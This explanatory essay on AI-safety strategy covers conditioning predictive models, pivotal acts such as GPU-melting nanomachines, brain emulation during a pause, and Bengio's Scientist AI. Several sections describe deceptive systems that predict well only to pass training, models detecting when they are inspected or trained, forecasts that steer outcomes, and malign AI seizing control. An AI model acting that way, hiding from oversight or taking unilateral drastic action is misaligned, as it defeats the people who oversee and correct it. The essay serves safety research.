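The country with the best AI might not build the most industry. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, and whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial one. Binder thinks competition would make it hard for any country to hold back. A government that could clear land and build power lines within weeks might overtake one that had a better factory design but took years to approve each site.

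## What could a leading actor do with either technology to lower the risk?

Whole brain emulation would help most if rivals agreed to pause AI development long enough for emulated researchers to do their work. Nano-scale manufacturing could supply the microscopes and computers for that work, but it would also make weapons easier to produce in bulk and an arms race harder to stop. In late 2026, no company has a long enough lead to build either technology before its rivals catch up.

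### Why the leader would have to hurry

Rivals would soon have predictive models as good as the leader's, and a careless request takes almost no effort to make. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the largest difficulties with their approach. Even a modest, well-meant request can be dangerous. In one of their examples, a member of the leading team asks about their own future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or looks up stock prices for the year they plan to retire. Both questions are about distant dates, when a malign superintelligence may exist and control the answer. A leader therefore needs rules for its own staff as well, from filters that block obviously unsafe prompts to company-wide plans for testing and deployment.

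The danger grows with the number of users. Suppose twenty groups have such a model, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of making a disastrous request. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 64%. If the leader becomes perfectly careful and the other nineteen don't change, the chance falls only to 62%.

Predictive models would also shorten the time available, because people could use them to predict advances in AI as easily as advances in safety. Some developers might skip the research and train an AI to take whatever actions lead to a future that a predicted person approves of. That future might only look good, which is the problem of the missing diamond again. Hubinger and colleagues expect that once a model can predict a full solution to alignment, there will be very little time left to use it.

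Lucassen and colleagues raise, as an open question, the bleaker possibility that if these predictions are as dangerous as they seem, somebody else will almost certainly make the fatal mistake before a careful team can use its strategy.

### Three risks to balance

Lucassen and colleagues describe three ways the leading actor could fail. Timeout risk is the chance that it does too little and somebody else causes a catastrophe first. Simulation risk is the chance that it asks its model for too much and gets the work of a malign superintelligence. Downside risk is the chance that it causes a catastrophe directly, perhaps because its model was secretly an agent or because the predicted humans had a bad plan.

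The benefit of reducing one risk depends on the size of the others. With a 90% timeout risk and a 20% downside risk, the chance of success is 8%. Halving the downside risk raises this only to 9%, while cutting the timeout risk to 80% doubles it to 16%. Lucassen and colleagues therefore advise moving risk from the larger categories to the smaller ones. When they wrote, nobody was running such predictions, so simulation risk was close to zero. They suggested that people could accept more of it in order to reduce the other risks.

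For example, a user could ask for an alignment paper that named experts have approved with high confidence. This lowers downside risk but raises simulation risk. Asking for the results of a long, uninterrupted research project lowers timeout risk but also raises simulation risk. A developer could instead lower simulation risk by removing text about dangerous AI from the training data, but the resulting model would be less capable, which raises downside and timeout risk.

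Asking the model for a powerful technology is worse than asking it for alignment research directly. The user takes on simulation risk to get the design, then has to spend years building it, which adds to timeout risk and creates new ways to cause a disaster. Lucassen and colleagues calculate that if a plan has two independent steps, having the model predict both is better than having it predict one and carrying out the other. With a nanofactory, the user has to carry out the building step, because nobody can copy a working machine out of a predicted world.

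The table extends their toy example to illustrate the effect of each technology. In the example, alignment research takes 35 years on average to succeed and dangerous AI takes 25 to arrive, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent and normally distributed, research finishes first only 8% of the time. The other rows use invented numbers, and the last column adds a 20% chance that the design has a malign source and a 10% chance of an accident.

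| Plan | Alignment solved | Dangerous AI arrives | Solved in time | Solved in time, with no other disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technology | 35 years | 25 years | 8% | 8% |
| Emulation saves 15 years of research but takes five to build | 25 years | 25 years | 50% | 36% |
| Manufacturing brings alignment forward by ten years and AI by five | 25 years | 20 years | 24% | 17% |
| Manufacturing brings both forward by ten years | 25 years | 15 years | 8% | 6% |

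In the last row, the actor is worse off than if it had done nothing, because it took on extra risk and gained no time relative to dangerous AI. This is the main problem with using manufacturing to get more compute. Emulation looks better only because five years is a small part of the schedule. If dangerous AI were three years away, a technology that took five years to build would be useless without a pause.

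### The two technologies in lists of pivotal acts

Both technologies were on lists of pivotal acts years before the 2023 paper. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, the 2015 encyclopedia entry that introduced the term, describes an AI that is not allowed to model human minds in detail but can build molecular nanotechnology. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, then use the device to emulate fifty researchers at 10,000 times human speed.

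The entry doesn't claim that this would save the world, since the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. But they would no longer be racing everyone else at equal speed, and they would have almost unlimited time to check their work. They would do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year. Today, 1% of the world's AI hardware could run 25 emulations, which would do 125 researcher-years of work in the same time, or 4,000 times less. A large human research team could match that, so the first emulations would probably fall far short of the event that Arbital describes.

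Arbital's list includes nanotechnology only if it gives its owners a direct route to something else on it, such as emulating researchers or preventing hostile superintelligences. Getting more compute for predictive models is not on the list. Arbital explicitly excludes making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that AI helped to prove in November 2026.

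The entry compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears. A red ace stands for a good superintelligence and a black ace for a disaster. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

Arbital's list of catastrophes also includes a detailed brain scan because, as critics of emulation research warn, it might lead to brain-like AI without human values.

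The best-known nanotechnology example is much more aggressive. A wiki page, also called *Pivotal act*, lists self-copying machines that spread through the open air and melt all GPUs, the chips that run AI, but do nothing else. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, uses burning all GPUs to illustrate how much power it would take to stop every other AI project. He argues that any system able to do this would be too powerful for weakness alone to make it safe.

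Even melting the chips would not be enough. In the discussion collected in *Pivotal Act Intentions*, one critic points out that governments would treat the responsible team as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. To prevent this, the team would have to defeat every army or become a world government. A defender of pivotal acts agrees that melting the chips would count as one only if something also stopped people from making new chips.

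One reply to Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests running thousands of very fast emulations of the best thinkers. They could monitor AI projects around the world and step in before any became dangerous, without destroying property on a large scale. However, an AI that could figure out emulation would need broad scientific ability, so it might be almost as hard to make safe as the systems it was supposed to guard against.

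The two technologies would be more useful together than separately. A molecular factory could make the thousands of microscopes that a human brain scan requires, and the computer memory that accounts for most of the cost of running an emulation. Making these seems a better use of the factory than making hardware to train larger predictive models, because the extra compute would go to research on the unsolved problem of AI safety.

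### Quicker uses of a predictive model

Hubinger and colleagues list other ways to lower the risk with a predictive model, none of which requires building a scanner or a factory. One is to ask the model what would happen after the release of a particular AI. People could probably trust a prediction of disaster, and might use it to persuade the developers not to release the system. But the method would miss a malign AI that could hide the damage from cameras, so people could not trust a prediction that all would be well. A malign source might also falsely predict disaster to stop people from releasing a safe system.

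A user could also ask for predictions a few days to a week ahead and use them to choose between plans. Hubinger and colleagues think this is quite risky but might still be safe when longer forecasts are not. The user could, for example, test many arguments to find which would persuade other laboratories to slow down, delay a release or join forces. But the same method could find convincing arguments for false claims, so users should first make sure that what they are arguing for is true.

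The model's owner could also make money by using it to predict advances in fields unrelated to AI, then fund safety research or pay researchers to stop making AI more powerful. The extra income is unlikely to change the direction of an industry that already spends close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres, but it could greatly help alignment research, which is a small field.

Warnings and persuasion could work within weeks, so they look more useful than either technology to a leading actor in a hurry. They could also help bring about the agreement that emulation needs. Weaker models might be useful here too. They will exist earlier, when a malign superintelligence is less likely to appear soon, so people could more safely use them for longer forecasts, such as how an AI policy would turn out.

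### Should one actor do it alone?

Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argues against any plan in which one laboratory uses its AI to shut down all the others by force, for example with nanotechnology aimed at rivals' chips. Critch thinks such a plan does harm long before anybody carries it out. Rivals who hear of it will fear for their property and physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. The laboratory will also have to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and these people may come to distrust each other. If the laboratory gets the technology, it will feel pressure to use it before somebody intervenes.

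Critch thinks humanity should have a way to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers planning and building it. A laboratory that has developed surprising capabilities could instead show them to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that many states and companies could each make part of a large change. This would be harder to coordinate, but it would alarm fewer people and would not change the whole world at once.

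John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though people had already shown how frightening it was and there were plenty of ideas for regulating it. He thought aiming for one actor's decisive act was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than aiming for joint action by governments, even after allowing for how rivals would react. A year later, he conceded he had been somewhat too pessimistic, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work.

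As an alternative, Critch imagined a worldwide network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky objected that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would control the network, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused.

Another reply is that causing harm is different from failing to prevent it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators blocked some tests, which avoided harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the lack of testing. Likewise, a careful laboratory that refuses to act might avoid causing harm itself but fail to prevent a less careful one from causing a catastrophe.

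People also disagree about whether safety usually comes from single decisive acts. In the comments on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one participant compares AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection rather than one heroic intervention. Another answers that advanced AI is a new kind of event, so past methods for making complex systems safe may be a poor guide.

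Critch's argument is much stronger against some uses of the technologies than others. A laboratory that emulated researchers to study alignment would not threaten anybody's property, and it could let outsiders watch the work. A laboratory with a molecular factory would find it harder to reassure people, because the same machine could make weapons as well as solar panels. Pointing to the weakness of governments suggests that the alternative may fail too, but it doesn't remove people's suspicion of the factory.

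### Weapons and concentrated power

Hubinger and colleagues warn that a state or terrorist group could get weapon designs from a predictive model by conditioning it on a world where a war or another disaster had prevented advanced AI. This is uncomfortably close to their advice for safe research, since conditioning the model to avoid a malign superintelligence doesn't stop a malicious user.

They therefore recommend strong security for the models and some secrecy about the models' capabilities, because rivals are more likely to achieve something once they know it is possible. Secrecy makes Critch's alternative harder, because he wants laboratories to show outsiders what their AI can do. Private demonstrations to a few officials might be a workable compromise.

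Nano-scale manufacturing would make the problem worse even if nobody invented a new weapon. A general-purpose factory could produce existing weapons in huge numbers, and one that could copy itself would undermine arms control. Counting missiles is useful to inspectors today because building many more takes a long time. A country whose factories doubled every 16 days could comply with a limit on inspection day and have 128 times the manufacturing capacity 16 weeks later.

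Fast doubling also gives a rival a reason to strike early. If the leader's capacity nearly quadruples every month, a country that feels threatened may think it has to act now or lose the chance. The leader may think the same about a rival that is about to finish its own first factory. Both sides could reason this way even if neither wanted war.

Concentrated power is a danger inside countries as well as between them. Rulers today depend on taxpayers, workers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Someone who owned self-copying factories run by AI would need far fewer of these people. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would help an owner who wanted to seize power.

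Governments would have little time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce roughly a century of technological progress in a decade, and recommends starting early on institutions for the problems that would follow. A simple rule for nano-scale manufacturing would allow only factories that are limited to certain products and cannot copy themselves. Their owner would lose most of the rapid growth that self-copying makes possible, but could still make memory chips and microscopes.

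### Emulation during an agreed pause

Delaying AI for a few years doesn't by itself make the world safe. Another comment on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* points out that a six-year delay could still be pivotal if people had a second plan that needed only six years. That second plan could be to use emulated researchers.

Emulations would do little to lower the risk without a pause in AI development, because they would probably arrive after human-level AI and compete with systems that kept improving. A pause would stop those systems from improving while people scanned brains, built emulations and let them work. But it would have to allow the use of existing AI in brain research. It would also have to allow each emulation to run on tens of thousands of AI chips, so inspectors would need a way to tell an emulation from a forbidden training run.

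Some supporters of emulation want to expand the field now, so that enough trained researchers are ready when a pause begins. Expanding early matters only if the pause is short or fragile, because if it were certain to last, there would be time to build up the field during it.

A simple calculation puts a limit on how much early preparation could help. Suppose emulation takes *T* months to develop once the pause begins, and would have taken *d* months longer without the preparation. The preparation makes the difference only if the pause lasts at least *T* months and then collapses within the next *d*. If the pause has the same chance of collapsing in every month, at a rate *h*, the probability of this is

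e^(−*hT*) × (1 − e^(−*hd*))

This probability is never more than *d*/(e*T*), where e is about 2.718. It comes closest to that limit when the expected length of the pause, 1/*h*, equals *T*. If an extra $100 million saves 0.3 months on a twelve-month project, the limit is 0.9%. If the pause lasts three months on average, the probability is only 0.2%, because the pause will probably collapse long before the emulations are ready. If it lasts five years on average, the probability is 0.4%, because the emulations will probably be ready in time even without the extra money.

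To find the overall benefit, we multiply by the chance that such a pause happens and emulations are useful in it, and by how much they would then reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the chance is 1% and the reduction is ten percentage points, the $100 million lowers the risk by at most about one in 100,000. Both numbers are guesses, and a supporter of emulation could reasonably make them several times larger.

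The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The pause is equally likely to collapse in any month.** A treaty that expired on a fixed date would be different. Saving nine days could then be decisive if the emulations were due that week, and worthless otherwise.
- **Emulations help as soon as they exist.** If they needed two years of research before they could make a difference, *T* would be 36 months and the limit would fall to 0.3%.
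- **AI is already very capable when the pause begins.** This is why *T* is only a year, and why *d* is so small: such an AI could quickly redo most of the earlier work. If the pause began with weaker AI and emulation took 20 years, preparation that saved two years could help with a probability of up to 3.7%.
- **Work on emulation doesn't affect the pause.** Visible progress might persuade governments to keep it going. A discovery about how brains learn might instead tempt somebody to break it.

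The third assumption matters most, because the case for spending on emulation now is much stronger if people expect an early pause lasting decades than a short one at the last moment.

### How far ahead is anyone in late 2026?

The public lead of the top companies is about three to six months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match scores already reached by the best proprietary models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177. A Mozilla report, covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives a similar figure for Chinese models and finds them much cheaper to use. According to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), chip controls and measures to stop companies distilling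 rivals' models could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

The earlier schedule for emulating a person would take nine months after human-level AI, if every step worked the first time. A 93-day lead would cover about a third of that. The first molecular factory would probably take years. Open-weight models make careless requests harder to prevent, because their users can remove any filters.

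The real lead may be longer, because companies do not release everything they have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources told Axios about unreleased models at the two companies that were far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believed their companies could release them safely. If such a model were six months ahead of the public ones, its owner would be about nine months ahead of the best open-weight model.

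That would still not give either company a clear lead over the other. Both have such models, and in October and November both produced the same major results in theoretical computer science, sometimes within days of each other. These models also look like a poor basis for careful prediction, because the companies have found them hard to control even in internal tests.

Staff at the two companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use or to stop training more powerful ones. Keeping them internal would protect the lead but leave a few people in sole control of the most capable AI. A company that stopped alone could lose its lead within months, but if all the leading developers stopped together, each would keep its position for as long as the agreement held.

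## Why does aligning arbitrarily capable predictive models remain unsolved?

More computing power makes a predictive model more capable but doesn't raise the human limit, and nobody knows how to safely use abilities beyond that limit. A model can also fail in other ways below the limit, and most of these failures become harder to detect as models improve.

Suppose the human limit for some problem is 5,000 researcher-years, the work of a thousand scientists over five years, and each generation of models can fit ten times as much work into one answer as the last. A model that can do 500 researcher-years of work is well within the limit, and its successor just reaches it. The next model can do 50,000, so only a tenth of what it can do is within the limit, and for the model after that, only a hundredth is. These numbers are invented, and some problems need insight more than labour, but any model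 that keeps improving will eventually far exceed a fixed limit.

Better models also make the same unsafe request more dangerous. A weak model asked for superhuman work may produce a clumsy imitation of a malign superintelligence, which experts could see through. A stronger model imitates every kind of author better, including a malign superintelligence.

Hubinger and colleagues advise never asking a model for more than it can do, but this advice stops working once the model's abilities exceed those of any human. Nearly all the conditions they discuss work by making a human author more likely, and no condition can make a human the likely author of something no human could write.

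In practice, the limit may be lower still. Models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps. To keep the model predicting a human, the steps must be ones a person would take, but the steps that are easy for people differ from those that are easy for AI models. A user who lets the model divide the work to suit its strengths may get better results, but also makes it more likely that the model is predicting an AI. A careless rival can therefore get better results from an equally good model.

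### Forecasts that change events

A forecast can bring about what it predicts. If investors trust a model that predicts a share price will fall, they may sell, and the price will fall. A model cannot learn how to handle this from historical data, because its forecasts never influenced the events in that data. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking its influence into account.

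Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the probability of a run on a bank. A high figure frightens depositors, so the true probability depends on the published one. Call a forecast self-confirming if publishing it makes it correct, and suppose this is true of 2%, 50% and 98%. Developers commonly score forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. The expected loss of a self-confirming forecast *p* is

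−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.098 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.098 |
| 98.5% | 98.25% | 0.088 |

A model that selected its forecast for accuracy would output one of the extremes. Its score would not favor calm over a bank run, because both are equally predictable.

Such a model might not report the true probability. The last row assumes that, near the top, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the chance of a run. The model then improves its score by exaggerating slightly, because a higher forecast makes the outcome more certain.

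Hubinger and colleagues worry that on a larger scale, the same incentive to make the world predictable could favour forecasts that lead to people's deaths, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Because users would reject a forecast that looked terrible, the incentive would favour predictable futures that look good to people who can't judge them well. A forecast of a bank run can also come true although nobody wants the run, because each depositor is still safer withdrawing. A forecast that a rival will soon finish a molecular factory could likewise help bring about that outcome by starting a race.

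One remedy is to have the model predict a world in which nobody reads its forecast. People could commit to ignoring some forecasts, chosen by a random draw, and the user would then condition on the draw coming up "ignore". If there is a 0.1% chance that a malign AI exists and can fake the draw, ignoring one forecast in 100 leaves a 9% risk that the model predicts a world containing that AI. Ignoring half of them cuts the risk to 0.2%, but people then lose the use of those forecasts. Even this fails if other AI systems guess what the model would have predicted and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the user probably needs to condition on a world without any powerful AI, which is stricter than excluding only malign ones.

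Another approach is to score two predictors on the same event and reward each only for doing better than the other. Neither then gains by making the event more certain, since that helps both equally. In the bank example, a predictor that moved from 98% to 98.5% while the other's forecast stayed the same would worsen its relative score. This removes the reward for exaggeration, but the two predictors do equally well whether they agree on 2% or on 98%, so somebody still has to choose between a calm bank and a failing one. Developers could reward forecasts that lead to good outcomes, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that this would amount to building an agent.

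### Data from a simulated world

A model might also make predictions as if its training data came from a simulated world. Whoever runs the simulation can change anything in it, including what the model's "cameras" show next. This differs from simulation risk, in which the model predicts what a malign AI would write.

A future malign AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor's situation. If it ran a thousand, and the predictor assigned each the same probability as the real world of being the source of its data, the predictor would assign a 99.9% probability to being in a simulation. The AI could then influence the predictor's real-world predictions by choosing what happens in the simulations after a certain date.

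No prompt can rule out that the model's observations come from a simulation, because a simulation could contain any observation. Ending the training data early doesn't help either. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want to train the model to predict only the physical process that collected its data, not every source that might have produced similar data. But a model that considers every possible source may be simpler to describe, and training may favour simpler models.

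This is the most speculative of the failures. Considering the possibility of a simulation doesn't improve a model's score during training, so a model may never devote capacity to it. But a very capable model that searches widely for explanations is more likely to consider it, and more compute makes such a search easier.

### Getting at what the model has worked out

The puzzle of the missing diamond is also unsolved. Developers could train a model to answer "is the diamond still there?" using examples where people know the answer. These examples can't distinguish a model that reports what it has inferred about the diamond from one that predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude, because both would answer all of them correctly. The two differ only when people are wrong or can't tell, and developers have no reliable examples of those cases.

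The same problem arises with a molecular factory. A model may compute that the machines will fail after a few generations of copying, yet still output a confident paper because it predicts that researchers would have published one.

Solving this would remove much of the limit. Users could condition the model on facts instead of observations, so they could specify that no other powerful AI exists. They could also ask directly whether a design works, whoever wrote it.

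### Systems that only appear to predict

Everything so far assumes that training produced a system that aims to predict, but a system with other aims might predict well only to get through training. Hubinger and colleagues consider this danger smaller for predictors than for any other promising kind of AI they know, because prediction is a simple goal. A system that already models the world well needs little more to aim at predicting the next token, whereas a description of what people want would be long and complicated. Training on text also rewards only the prediction of the next token, which gives a system little reason to plan ahead for its own ends.

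But the system also has to encode how people collected its data, whereas a deceptive system can work that out when it needs to. Suppose each extra bit of description halves the chance that training finds a system. If describing the data collection takes ten more bits than describing some simple harmful goal, training is about a thousand times more likely to find the deceptive system. Developers could reduce this disadvantage by collecting data in the most straightforward way possible.

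Even a model that only predicts could create a dangerous program. To solve a hard problem efficiently, it might search internally through many possible programs and run one that has aims of its own. The model would have no reason to avoid this, whereas an agent that shared human values would. It might also treat the world's other computers as part of its own resources and try to use them to improve its predictions.

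These problems are hard to detect from a model's predictions. Many of the most useful predictions are about worlds that never existed, so nobody can check them against what happened. Developers can mix in questions about real events, but a deceptive model may recognise those questions or risk a false answer in the hope that nobody checks it. Greater capability makes this worse, because understanding its own situation eventually helps a model predict better, and deception requires the same understanding.

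### Would emulation move the limit?

Emulated people count as people here, so their work would extend what humans can do without AI. Their speed would matter a great deal. At five times human speed, about the most that the hardware described earlier allows, a century of experience takes 20 years. Twenty-five emulations at that speed would do 625 researcher-years of work in five years, which adds only an eighth to the 5,000 in the example. A thousand emulations at a hundred times human speed would do 500,000 researcher-years in the same period and raise the limit about a hundredfold. If each generation of models is ten times more capable, that increase covers two more generations.

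Working emulations would also make some requests to a predictive model safer. Today, a user who conditions the model on emulations existing has to describe an unlikely world. Once emulated researchers were publishing, their work would appear in the training data, and the model could plausibly attribute exceptional work to one of them. The data would also include exceptional work by AI systems, so this would help only where emulations were the more likely authors.

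In the best case, emulated researchers find a way to align models of any capability, so people no longer need to limit how capable models are. Someone would still have to check the solution. Living experts could not read centuries of research, so they would have to rely on other emulations, tests, or a final argument short enough to follow. The emulations might also have changed a lot by then, since nobody knows how living for centuries affects a person. Rivals would have to wait too, because the solution would come too late if somebody had already released an unsafe model.

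Nano-scale manufacturing by itself would add to what models can do without moving the limit in this way. It would help people keep up only if they used it for something else, such as emulations.

### Other attempts to get past the limit

Users could ask the model how to condition it better. People are more likely to work this out than to fully solve alignment, so a successful answer is less likely to have come from a malign AI. If people had a 10% chance of finding better conditioning and a 0.1% chance of solving alignment, and the probability of a malign AI were also 0.1%, the risk that it wrote a successful answer would be about 1% for the conditioning request and 50% for the alignment request. Research today also makes the conditioning request safer, because it makes the predicted researchers more likely to succeed. But they could conclude that no safe method exists, and a leading actor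 might have used up its whole lead to find this out. Any method they found would still be limited to what humans could do.

#### Proofs

Machine-checked proofs can take people beyond the limit in mathematics, but Hubinger and colleagues doubted in 2023 that they would be much use elsewhere. The proofs of October and November 2026 make the approach look more useful, because people could accept original results that Lean had checked without trusting the systems that found them. If people also fixed the theorem in advance and looked only at whether Lean accepted the proof, a malign author would have very little room to influence them.

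Formal proofs are hard to extend to alignment. Nobody has managed to state "this AI will not harm people" as a theorem, and a proof about a simplified model of an AI may not hold for the real one.

#### Amplifying human judgement

In imitative amplification, a person answers a question with help from copies of a model, and developers train the model to imitate the result, then repeat the process with the improved model. If the person splits every question into ten smaller ones, an answer can draw on a million smaller answers after six rounds. In principle, this could achieve far more than any person could alone while still relying on human judgement at every step.

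Repeatedly training a predictive model on text it helped to write makes it more likely to predict AIs or itself. If it predicts itself, almost any output counts as correct. One round that imitates a malign AI could also corrupt every later round. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people might avoid these problems by always splitting questions into strictly simpler ones. The process should then settle on a single result, and a model that predicts that result would just reach it sooner. But they doubt that people could do this reliably in practice.

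#### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out what it is doing. They could look for signs of long-term goals, or check whether the model represents one physical process of data collection. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that training would usually produce a genuine predictor and that interpretability tools would confirm it. Training a network to pass these checks is riskier, because it might learn to hide whatever researchers look for.

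A capable model might also detect that it is being inspected. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which language models detected noise that researchers had added to their internal activity. Developers often add such noise during training, so a model might learn to detect when it is being trained.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is designed to avoid the limit by estimating whether statements are true, which doesn't require predicting what an author would write. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI.

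The system treats the truth of a claim as one possible reason why people make it, so a single fact about a compound could explain reports from dozens of laboratories. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour such explanations because each one accounts for a lot of data. This assumption is still untested, and a shared mistake could also explain why many sources agree.

To handle cases like the bank run, developers would train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its forecasts. If several forecasts would be self-confirming, separate software would choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. It could pick the forecast with the lowest chance of harm, which is 2% in the bank run example.

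In the missing diamond example, the system would write out the statements its answer depends on and give each a probability. Training would penalise explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partially solves the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that never appears in words.

They also define mathematically what it means for a predictor to be disinterested, or have no stake in the consequences. In their example, published forecasts influence whether a number moves up or down at each step. Swapping up and down everywhere leaves the problem unchanged, so a disinterested predictor's forecasts must swap too. It therefore cannot steer the number towards +5 without steering it just as hard towards −5. But it could still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. In the real world, the protection depends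 on how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues have not analysed.

#### How strong is the safety proof?

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All possible predictors are sorted into narrow bands by how well they do in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share in a band. The argument that both should be small is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes, and training contains no signal that rewards them.

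In one example from Bengio and colleagues, the predictor has to block harmful replies from a mental-health chatbot. To cause a disaster, it must wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make each mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure does, and if a single misunderstanding about vulnerable users caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be 1%.

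Nobody can currently calculate *C* or *R*. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that *R* is not small, but a search that found none would not prove that *R* is small.

The theorem measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign given the same data, so it doesn't cover mistakes that such a reasoner would also make. For example, it would give no protection if the data led the reasoner to conclude that the world is a simulation.

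Small risks can also add up. The system would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by more than a set limit. Suppose the limit were 0.01 and the system released 1,000 answers that each came just under it. If the increases added up, the odds of harm would grow about 22,000-fold, turning a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would need a further argument to rule this out.

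Using a predictor to get a nanofactory design raises another problem, because other software has to propose the designs. Suppose it proposes a million, ten of which work, and the predictor wrongly approves one bad design in a thousand. It would approve about 1,000 bad designs, so around 99% of the approved ones would fail. Improving the search for designs that the predictor rates highly also makes it better at finding the predictor's mistakes, and likewise flaws in the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand such a search would arguably solve alignment by itself, though their theorem doesn't require one that good.

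#### Who thinks it will work?

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as an agent, and that the method falls short in both theory and practice. Another objection is that a very capable predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its model of the world could act like persistent goals even if nobody trained it to have any.

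Bengio is more optimistic. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, reports that Bengio believes developers could turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July version of the paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves the safety of such agents to future work. Wiblin also reports the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the best models are advancing fast and are expensive to match.

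LawZero has received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is less than 0.03% of what companies will spend on AI chips and data centres this year. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to monitor other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside other, partly independent controls.

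Judging a software update or an email is much easier than designing a molecular factory, because a system can learn from many similar cases. Such a system could therefore be useful long before anyone knows whether it is safe at arbitrary levels of capability.

### Could alignment keep pace with capability?

The human limit may be too pessimistic because an AI author might not be malign. If 99% of the AIs that a model might predict were honest, a request far beyond the human limit would carry about a 1% risk instead of near certainty. Developers might be able to raise the share of honest AIs, since Tice and colleagues improved the behaviour of small models by adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data.

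Hubinger and colleagues make a strong argument that asking a model to predict the work of future AIs does little to lower the overall risk unless people can also change which AIs it predicts. If most future AIs are honest, predicting them is fairly safe, but then the world was probably going to be safe anyway. If most are dishonest, the predictions are dangerous in the case where people need them.

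A better case for optimism is that people could work up to aligning an arbitrarily capable model in steps. They could use a model below the limit to help align a slightly more capable one, then use that one to help align the next. Hubinger and colleagues hope that the first models able to transform the world will still be below the limit, which would give people time to start this process. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise lists helping people build smarter AI safely as one of three main uses for Scientist AI.

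This approach needs very reliable steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, ten in a row succeed only 60% of the time. For a 90% chance of completing all ten, each must succeed about 99% of the time. People can repeat a failed step if they notice the failure, so detecting failures matters as much as avoiding them. Detecting them gets harder once the models can do work that people can't check.

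The steps also have to be small, so that people can learn from each model what to expect from the next. A molecular factory that increased compute several thousandfold within months would replace many small steps with one large one. Its owner could use the new hardware gradually, but would have to resist using it to build even more powerful predictive models, which was its purpose in the proposal.
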